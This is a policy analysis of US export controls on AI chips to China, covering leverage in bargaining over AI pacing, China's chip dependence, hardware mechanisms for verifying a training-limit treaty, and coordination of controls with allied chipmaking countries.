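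How long a leader can pause before a rival catches up depends heavily on compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that halts while a follower six months behind continues. It assumes that the follower needs twelve months to catch up, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower gets much of its progress (81% at the start, in Gan's calibration) from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time falls to 4.4 months. On these assumptions, the follower's shortage of compute accounts for well over half of the time the leader could pause. The figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

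Some analysts think the United States already has enough of a lead to slow down on its own. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, a lead of several years, while the lead in research is only a few months. American companies could therefore cap the compute they use for research and keep selling AI services without losing much. The newsletter essay *America First* similarly observes that the need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. If these writers are right, controls help the United States set its own pace without an agreement, which might be good for safety but would replace coordination rather than lead to it.

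In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any lead the United States has, so it would probably require other countries' cooperation. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate as hard as possible. It would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, whereas Amodei wants the controls in place throughout. Washington can take a year or two of extra care without asking China for anything, but if a decade is needed, China has to agree, and the controls matter mainly for how they affect its willingness to do so.

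### Holding the line or trading it away

An export control can help a negotiator by weakening the other side's position or by serving as something to give up. The two uses are hard to combine, because a government that will never lift a control cannot trade it for concessions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step of the plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauded the White House for setting up the incident channel. He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not take the lead. Under this plan, China would face the same controls whether or not it agreed to pace itself, so the controls would give it no reason to agree, though it might still do so out of fear of an accident.

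*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries, an exchange the subtitle describes as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, Goldstein and Salib had argued that the rational American response was international collaboration, not a race.

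Gan's model suggests why Washington might do better to bargain with the threat of new restrictions than with relief from old ones. A follower with as much compute as the leader could break out of an agreement so fast that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So giving China large numbers of chips in return for a pacing agreement would make the agreement harder to keep. Promising not to add restrictions avoids this problem because it leaves China's position unchanged. But the promise has value only if Beijing believes that Washington would otherwise impose the restrictions and that it would keep its word.

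### A small bargaining model

A simple model with invented numbers shows what leverage can and can't do. Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 1, which stands for whatever advantage comes from reaching the most powerful AI first. The United States, as leader, wins with probability *p*, and China wins with probability 1 − *p*. Racing also carries a probability *r* of a disaster that destroys the prize for both.

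On average, racing is then worth *p*(1 − *r*) to the United States and (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) to China. A deal avoids the disaster and divides the prize, with a share *s* for China and 1 − *s* for the United States. China gains from the deal if *s* is at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The United States gains if 1 − *s* is at least *p*(1 − *r*). Both are willing to sign when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − *p*(1 − *r*).

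Let the risk of disaster be 0.3, and suppose that tighter controls raise the American chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8.

| American chance of winning | Least China would accept | Most the United States would give | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The controls help an American negotiator, who can now offer China half as much as before and still get a deal. But they don't widen the range of deals that both sides would accept. The width of that range is *r*, whatever the value of *p*. The range exists because a deal lets both sides avoid the disaster, and the controls only change which divisions of the prize fall within it.

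At *p* = 0.6, an equal split falls inside the range, so both countries would prefer it to racing. At *p* = 0.8 it falls outside, because the United States expects more from racing than from sharing equally. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China won't accept second place, then controls that work well can lead Washington to reject the only kind of deal China would sign.

In the model, China should accept anything above 0.14. Real governments may hold out for more, from pride or because they fear what a stronger rival would do with its advantage. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (May 2026), an opinion piece, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the writer mentioned that the Americans and the Soviets had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Qi (2026), in the *Global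 Times* report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", which in the model would be a deal with a very small *s*.

Expectations about the future matter as much as the present balance, so American leverage is worth less today than the current gap suggests if everyone expects it to fade. Under a freeze that stops both countries where they stand, China's share might be fixed at 0.2. If China thinks the American chance of winning will stay at 0.8, racing is worth only 0.14 to it, and it should accept the freeze. But if it expects to build its own chip industry and bring the American chance back down to 0.6, racing is worth 0.28, and it should refuse. Gan's pause has the same problem, because the finding that both countries gain from it assumes that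 their shares of control stay the same.

The two governments may also disagree about how likely the United States is to win. If Washington puts the chance at 0.8 and Beijing puts it at 0.6, China wants at least 0.28 and the United States will give at most 0.44, so the range of possible deals shrinks to 0.16. If both also put the risk of disaster at only 0.15, China wants at least 0.34 and the United States will give at most 0.32, so no deal is possible. If they agreed on the odds, some deal would leave both better off.

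The last case is a leader who thinks the risk is small. With *r* at 0.05, the whole gain from a deal is 0.05, and the drawbacks of inspections might easily outweigh it. If they do, the leader won't want a deal and will have little use for leverage to get one. President Trump, who in September wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", seems to be such a leader. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, note that he had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

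Leicht and Singer also doubt that Beijing's rejection of pacing is permanent. They read it as a product of the rivalry and think it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own AI systems. In the model, China's estimate of *r* would then rise, which would lower the least it would accept. A similar change in Washington would raise the most the United States would give. Shared evidence of danger can therefore widen the range for a deal, but chip controls can do so only if they change the risk itself. They could lower the risk if a long lead gave American companies time to test their systems, or raise it if a Chinese government desperate to catch up cut corners.

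The model also leaves out any Chinese response other than racing or signing an agreement. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that said China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort. If that could happen, leverage becomes dangerous beyond a certain point, though nobody can say where that point is.

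### Whether China can do without American chips

Controls give Washington leverage only while China needs what they withhold. Estimates from 2026 suggest it still needs a great deal. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lagged even the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Quantity is a bigger problem for China than quality. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1% to 2% of the American total. Anthropic, citing a comparison of the two companies' product plans, put Huawei's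 total at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Everyone cited in the previous paragraph favours controls. By contrast, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the controls were hastening China's progress. It reported that analysts expected Huawei's next chips to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. If Feith's comparison is correct, Huawei had still not matched the H100 a year later. ITIF's argument about incentives is more convincing. Chinese companies that can't rely on American suppliers have a reason to buy from Chinese ones, and those sales pay for better chips later.

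Feith replied that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable controls to spur it on. This shows that Beijing would have tried to make its own chips in any case, but not how hard it would have tried. According to ITIF, China set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third, set up after the 2022 controls, was 69% larger than the second. But three funds are too few to separate the effect of the controls from that of a plan already under way.

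A change in what China buys is stronger evidence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Beijing's strategy as keeping its access to high-end American chips while building up its own industry. Yet ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by September 2025, when Nvidia had permission to sell the H20, China's internet regulator had "once again" told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. Feith offered several explanations for China's similar reluctance to buy the H200. Some officials may want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips. Others may be waiting for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, or may already be getting better chips by other means.

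Those other means are substantial. Feith cited an independent analysis which estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute China had. Smuggling and remote access help explain why Chinese firms have, on Parrack's figure, about a ninth of the American total when Huawei can produce only 1% or 2% as much as the Americans. China depends on foreign chips far more than its official policy suggests, so Washington could hurt it badly by closing the gaps in the controls. But while those gaps remain, China won't concede much in return for being allowed to buy chips legally.

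Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are not a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls. AI developers increasingly improve their models by other means, such as more efficient algorithms, and DeepSeek built highly competitive models despite its limited supply of chips. Countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, and smaller models are often enough for that. Washington has also changed the rules so often that neither its suppliers nor its allies can plan around them.

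Anthropic responds to the point about algorithms by arguing that finding better ones takes many experiments, which use compute, so the side with more chips also tends to find more improvements. Chinese executives seem to agree that the shortage hurts. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. Even a temporary or partial chokepoint gives Washington something to bargain with if China wants relief enough to give something up for it. Chatham House's complaint about erratic policy is harder to answer, because a US concession is worth little if the next administration,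 or the same one six months later, may withdraw it.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies. In the first, the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The paper estimates that the second policy would double the American advantage in 2027 alone, from 6 times to 12.

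| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking disappoints | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

With strict enforcement, the American lead in compute would be 17-fold instead of 5-fold if China's factories struggle, but only 5-fold instead of 3-fold if they do well. Washington's leverage by 2030 may therefore depend more on China's ability to make chips than on how BIS controls chip sales. That favours controls on chipmaking tools, which even ITIF supports. It also favours negotiating early, because Washington has a larger lead to bargain with in 2027 than it can count on having in 2030.

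Opponents of tight controls want China to depend on American technology so that Washington can gain leverage by threatening to cut it off. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November, and to others in the industry. Renting out compute would serve this purpose best, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, while a chip already in China will run for years. However, BIS has restricted such rentals since November. MacCarthy's account of Chinese thinking also suggests that Beijing fully understands the strategy, which makes it less likely to work.

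### What the controls have bought so far

The H20 was the first chip Washington openly bargained over. Nvidia had designed it to comply with American rules, but the administration blocked it in April 2025, which Nvidia said cost it $5.5 billion, and then reversed the decision in July. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Huang, who told the president that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to have none. Officials presented the reversal as a bargaining chip with China, and some hawks assumed that Beijing would make concessions in return. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets it as also an implicit admission that China's own pressure, through licences for critical raw materials and antitrust investigations of foreign companies, had worked.

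Washington asked for money in return for allowing the chip sales. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), the president first asked for 20% of the revenue and settled for 15% after negotiating with Huang. Nvidia and AMD were the ones paying, so China's government had conceded nothing. In December 2025 Trump cleared the stronger H200, again for payment, which Chatham House describes as a 25% tariff. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticized the United States for getting little in return for chips that China didn't want. According to Feith, Chinese firms had received no H200s by April 2026.

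Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, accepted that the administration was going to sell, and argued that it should worry less about keeping China a generation behind and more about keeping America's total compute ahead. Critics of these sales usually object instead that the chips are too powerful. A limit on the total compute sold to China would also be useful in negotiations, because Washington could raise or lower it gradually as China kept or broke its promises, whereas approving a new type of chip is a single large step that is hard to reverse.

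The one clear exchange between the two governments involved rare earths. These metals are used in magnets for electric motors, weapons and other products, and China dominates their supply. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms already subject to them. China then threatened retaliation and restricted exports of rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a deal in which Washington suspended its ownership rule and Beijing paused its rare earth restrictions. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), a summary of an interview, calls the deal a "freeze-for-freeze".

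So China will make concessions in return for relief from a control. But Washington gave up a weeks-old rule to get Beijing to lift restrictions it had imposed largely in response, which left both countries roughly where they had been in the summer. Beijing also learned that it could make the United States withdraw a control by threatening American industry. Feith regards the suspension as a serious mistake because it let restricted Chinese companies keep buying through subsidiaries. Rhodium Group expects the fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to tight controls in future, though it did not stop BIS from issuing its remote access rule in November 2026.

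Washington has not yet eased any control in exchange for a commitment on AI safety. It allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips in return for revenue, and suspended the ownership rule in return for minerals. The incident channel of September 2026 came with no announced easing of the chip rules, although Xi had reportedly wanted them eased. There is no public sign that Washington has ever proposed trading controls for safety commitments, so the record does not show that such a trade would fail. It also does not support the claim that controls have strengthened the American bargaining position on safety. At most, they have given Washington leverage that a later government might use.

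MacCarthy and his co-author Schonander would have the two countries start by sharing information about AI risks and ways to reduce them, with no expectation of an agreement. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy urged both countries before the summer's talks to choose "safety and cooperation, not security and confrontation". He and Schonander thought China might later adopt a safety regime like the American one. September's agreements looked quite similar to their proposal, and Washington did not need to offer chips to get them. Sharing information, though, is a small concession for each side. It is much harder to imagine a country making the large concession of limiting how capable models may become without pressure or something in return.

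The security framing makes it difficult to offer China access to chips as part of a bargain. If the United States keeps a chip from China because the Chinese army would use it, a president who offers that chip as a reward for good behaviour seems to be trading away national security. Former officials from Trump's own first administration called the H20 reversal "a strategic misstep" for roughly that reason. Congress may limit the president further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three export control bills in his second essay. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress before it approved sensitive licences. China would then have better reason to believe that the controls will last, but a president who wanted to exchange some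 of them for a Chinese promise on AI safety would first have to persuade Congress.

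## Whether chip controls supply the means to verify an agreement

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check on the other, because either could gain by cheating. Some researchers think chip controls are already creating the means to do this. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, a large training run takes thousands of them, and a company that applies for an export licence has to tell BIS who is buying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

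The argument works for counting chips that American companies sell abroad. It is much weaker for finding out what anyone does with them. American export records also leave out the chips that matter most to each side: those in American data centres and those that Chinese firms make or smuggle.

### From a licence to a meter

The readiness ratings in this table follow Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no new research.

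| Step | What it can show | What it can't show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Who had permission to buy | Where the chips went later | In use |
| Chip registry | Who last took responsibility for a chip | Whether the chip is still there | Near-term |
| Timed location check | That a chip is near a given server | Who is using it, and for what | Near-term |
| Inspection | How many chips a declared site holds | Sites that nobody declared | Usable now |
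| Workload monitoring | Whether chips seem to be training a model | Training that the operator disguises | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| On-chip meter | How much computing a chip has done | What chips without meters have done | Needs research |

A registry would give each chip an identity number and log every change of owner. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be accountable, which would give every seller a reason to vet its buyers carefully. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants BIS to build such a registry from chipmakers' sales data.

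Location checks would test whether the registry is right. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make a reply travel faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. However, anyone who extracts the key can answer from a place where the chip isn't, and a slow reply may only be due to a congested network.

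Researchers disagree somewhat about the value of these checks. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found a software version feasible and relatively cheap, and Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million for several years of operation. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and said earlier work had paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. It predicted that the checks would produce leads that inspectors would have to follow up in person.

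Even a perfect location check doesn't identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A location check on those chips would not have flagged this use.

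### Finding out what the chips are doing

A treaty would probably limit training, so inspectors would have to know how the chips were used. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator of a data centre declares what its chips have been doing, inspectors rerun a sample of that work to confirm it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

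Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, working at 40% of full speed, performs about 10^25 operations in a month. Its operator would have to account for roughly nine-tenths of the month's work to rule out a single violation, and even that wouldn't rule out a run spread over several months or sites. The inspectors would also need to repeat the sampled work on a computer that both governments trust not to leak secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

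Software can be used to guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who is trying to evade them. A physical limit on communication might be harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. But such a limit is becoming easier to get around, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

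The most direct method is a meter in the chip itself. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its designers meant the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. A secure version would put a second processor in a sealed case to record the chip's work or to stop the chip when a permit ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. Advanced chipmaking might not stay in the hands of so few companies for those five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design that engineers could add to existing chips. They thought it might take less than two years to design and test.

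Ansari argues that meters don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find, because even a government with excellent laboratories can't secretly modify thousands of chips one by one. A flaw that someone inserts at the factory is a bigger danger because it would reach every chip in a production run.

For now, an agreement would rely mainly on in-person inspections. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. It expects that a reliable international agreement reached today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, neither of which export controls provide.

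### Two treaties built on chip control

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would turn the present export controls into an incentive to follow an international AI agency's safety rules. Countries that signed would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found to be complying. Belfield based the model on nuclear non-proliferation, and argued that the incentive would keep working because chips go out of date too fast for anyone to stockpile them for long.

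The scheme would start with the registry, then add audits, then security features on the chips, and finally a refusal to sell to countries outside the agency. The first three steps resemble what American officials and legislators already want for catching smugglers. The last would be a real change, because BIS now decides who can buy chips largely by destination and ownership, and a Chinese company can't earn access by being careful with AI.

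Belfield acknowledged that the agreement would give more countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that divided countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, although it would offer China a way out of the controls. Belfield thought an agency of American allies, without China, was more likely. Such an agency could coordinate allies and some buyers, but it would leave the two leading AI powers with no check on each other.

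In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead from the start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research that would make the limits easier to evade. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

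Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the banned level, so small users could go unmonitored unless many of them pooled their chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and on-chip devices might later replace some visits.

Export controls have a smaller part in this plan than in Belfield's. They are one of its enforcement tools, alongside sanctions and visa bans, and with China inside the coalition, their targets would presumably be countries that stayed out. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records with intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that the political will for the plan does not exist and that it would give up the American lead. Losing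 that lead is awkward for defenders of today's controls, because a plan that could bind China would sacrifice the advantage the controls protect.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking, but to catch smugglers rather than to verify a treaty. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a defence bill for the 2027 budget year that includes the act. It next goes to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for a final vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).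 Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. This could be a timed location check or an audit at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest buyer move chips before the auditors arrived. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking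 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

The act would make location checks cheaper and more familiar, which would help any later treaty. But the committee's text covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. China would learn nothing from it about the much larger number of chips in the United States, so the checks could help the United States verify China's compliance but not the reverse.

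### The H20 as a test of trust

Tools designed to deny chips to China may be useless for checking an agreement if China won't allow them in its data centres. The best evidence so far is China's response to the H20, an Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed back into the country in July 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit proof. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

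Nvidia denied it in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, a story that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discussed. The trackers were in the shipments and did not show that the chips had a backdoor, but the secret tracking made the Chinese suspicion harder to dismiss.

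In defense of the Chip Security Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* asserts that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker. It only bars anyone from reading the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's working. A Chinese official could reasonably notice that the clause doesn't prohibit such a mechanism.

The regulator's complaint may not have been entirely about security. By September the same regulator was telling Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, and Beijing had its own reasons to favour Huawei. If the security fear was mostly a pretext, better engineering wouldn't have changed the decision. The H20 was also an ordinary purchase, so accepting a tracker would have brought China nothing beyond the chip. Under a treaty, China would get to inspect American data centres in return and might accept more monitoring.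 Still, the episode shows that Beijing will not accept an American assurance about an American chip when it has a reason to doubt it.

### Chips that no American record covers

An American registry would not include the chips that Huawei makes, which are few for now, and its record of a smuggled chip would end when the chip disappeared. Epoch AI, the research group whose analysis Feith cited, estimated that the smuggled chips in China were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If inspectors missed only 1% of that capacity, and the missed chips worked together at 40% of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in less than five days.

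Controls both reduce this problem and add to it. Restrictions on chipmaking tools limit the number of Chinese-made chips that nobody outside China has counted. But restrictions on chip sales turn purchases that would have left a record into smuggling, and they give Chinese firms a reason to hide what they have. Under a treaty, China would have to declare chips whose presence there is evidence of a crime under American law. Chinese companies would be unlikely to come forward unless the United States first promised not to prosecute them or cut off their suppliers.

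### What a joint design would change

A jointly designed scheme would cover both countries' chips and could use hardware whose plans anyone can read. Ansari describes proposals to build the sealed processor from open-source parts and to require several governments, perhaps a majority, to approve any change to a chip's permit. No single government could then switch off another country's data centres. Inspectors from either side could take apart randomly chosen chips to check whether they matched the plans.

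Some instruments could work regardless of who made the chip. IFP suggests attaching meters to a data centre's power supply to infer from its electricity use whether it is training models or running them. Chinese and American laboratories could each build the meters for the other country's sites, though each side would want to be sure that the other's meters measured only power.

Joint work is slower, and IFP favors speed. It proposes that an American consortium of government and industry develop the technology, but concedes in a footnote that US government involvement might lower foreign confidence in the result. An American consortium may be the right choice if governments need working prototypes within a year or two, but it risks repeating the H20 dispute over a more complex device.

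The two governments have not publicly taken up verification in their official dialogue, and it is absent from the outcomes they announced in September. IFP has urged American officials to use the dialogue to start discussing which verification technologies each country would use, and whether the two would audit each other or leave auditing to a third party.

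## Getting the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools to apply the same controls

Chip controls against China themselves require international coordination, because much of the supply chain is Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese. Since 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments have adopted controls close to the American ones, and they kept them while Washington was loosening its own controls on chips. But they have not gone as far as Washington wants, and in December 2026 the Dutch government was lobbying against an American bill intended to make them go further.

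### Why nobody wants to restrict alone

Suppose firms in three countries make the same kind of tool, and each country's sales of it to China are worth 10. Each government would give up sales worth up to 15 to keep the tool out of China altogether. If all three stop selling, each loses 10 and gains something it values at 15. If only one stops, it loses 10 and achieves nothing, because the other two take over its customers.

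Even if two of the countries promise to stop selling to China, the third still has a reason to continue. Once the others have stopped, it can sell China all 30 units, 20 more than before, whereas joining the ban would leave it only 5 better off. Holding it to the agreement would take a penalty for selling, or a reward for staying in, worth more than 15. In practice a toolmaker can't triple its output immediately, so the temptation is smaller at first.

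How many governments must agree depends on the tool. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government could deny them to China by itself, and it has never let ASML ship one there. Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials in tools for etching and for deposition, which lays thin films of material on a chip. An American ban on those tools without a Japanese one would mostly move sales to Japan.

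American firms already complain that Washington bars them from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. Washington restricted its own companies first and expected the allies to follow, but ChinaTalk reports that Congress has lost patience.

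### What each government did

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in January 2023, but didn't publish it. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

| Government | Main step of its own | Reason it gave | At stake in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines (2023), extended to older models (2024) | Military use, strategic dependence and keeping the Dutch technological lead | About a fifth of ASML's revenue |
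| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment (2023) | Preventing military use, with no country singled out | About two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 |
| South Korea | Has relied mainly on exemptions from American rules | Keeping its firms' Chinese factories running | Very roughly 40% of Samsung's flash memory output and of SK Hynix's working memory output |
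| Taiwan | Licences for strategic goods going to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (2025) | Arms proliferation and national security | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 |

Governments gave these reasons publicly, but they also had others. Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States persuaded Japan to act after Japanese equipment exports to China surged. Some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers. That may be why the Japanese rules don't mention China.

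Washington could penalize allies that didn't adopt similar controls by using the foreign direct product rule to restrict their companies' sales, because allied tools depend on American technology. When BIS extended the rule to more equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had comparable controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. An ally could therefore avoid US restrictions on its companies' sales by restricting those sales itself.

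In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over exports of two older ASML machines if they were going to advanced Chinese chip factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the same models, and ASML began applying to it instead of to the US. The Dutch trade minister cited security, and may well have been sincere, but the change also gave the Dutch government back a decision that the US had taken over.

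South Korea's position was more awkward because its two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have large factories in China that need a constant supply of American tools. BIS gave the companies a one-year exemption in October 2022 and an open-ended one a year later. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the open-ended exemption at the end of the year, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS then approved supplies for 2026 only. The companies can keep the factories running, but they now need approval each year, after losing an exemption they had good reason to think was permanent.

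### A consensus body that includes Russia

Governments already had a forum for agreeing on what to control, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee for joint controls, in 1996. Its 42 member states keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and they change those lists only by consensus. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has been able to block new controls on advanced technology.

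Wassenaar would have been unsuitable for this even without Russia. Taiwan isn't a member, and the founding document states that the arrangement will not target any state or group of states, whereas the chip controls are aimed chiefly at China. Members also decide for themselves whether to grant a licence, so two countries can list the same machine and treat the same Chinese buyer differently.

Governments have turned to smaller groups, such as the three-way understanding on tools, and to parallel national lists. Several governments added the same quantum computing and advanced chip technology items to their national rules, and in September 2024 BIS let exporters send these items without a licence to countries that had done so. In 2025 the European Union added items to its own list that the established regimes had failed to adopt.

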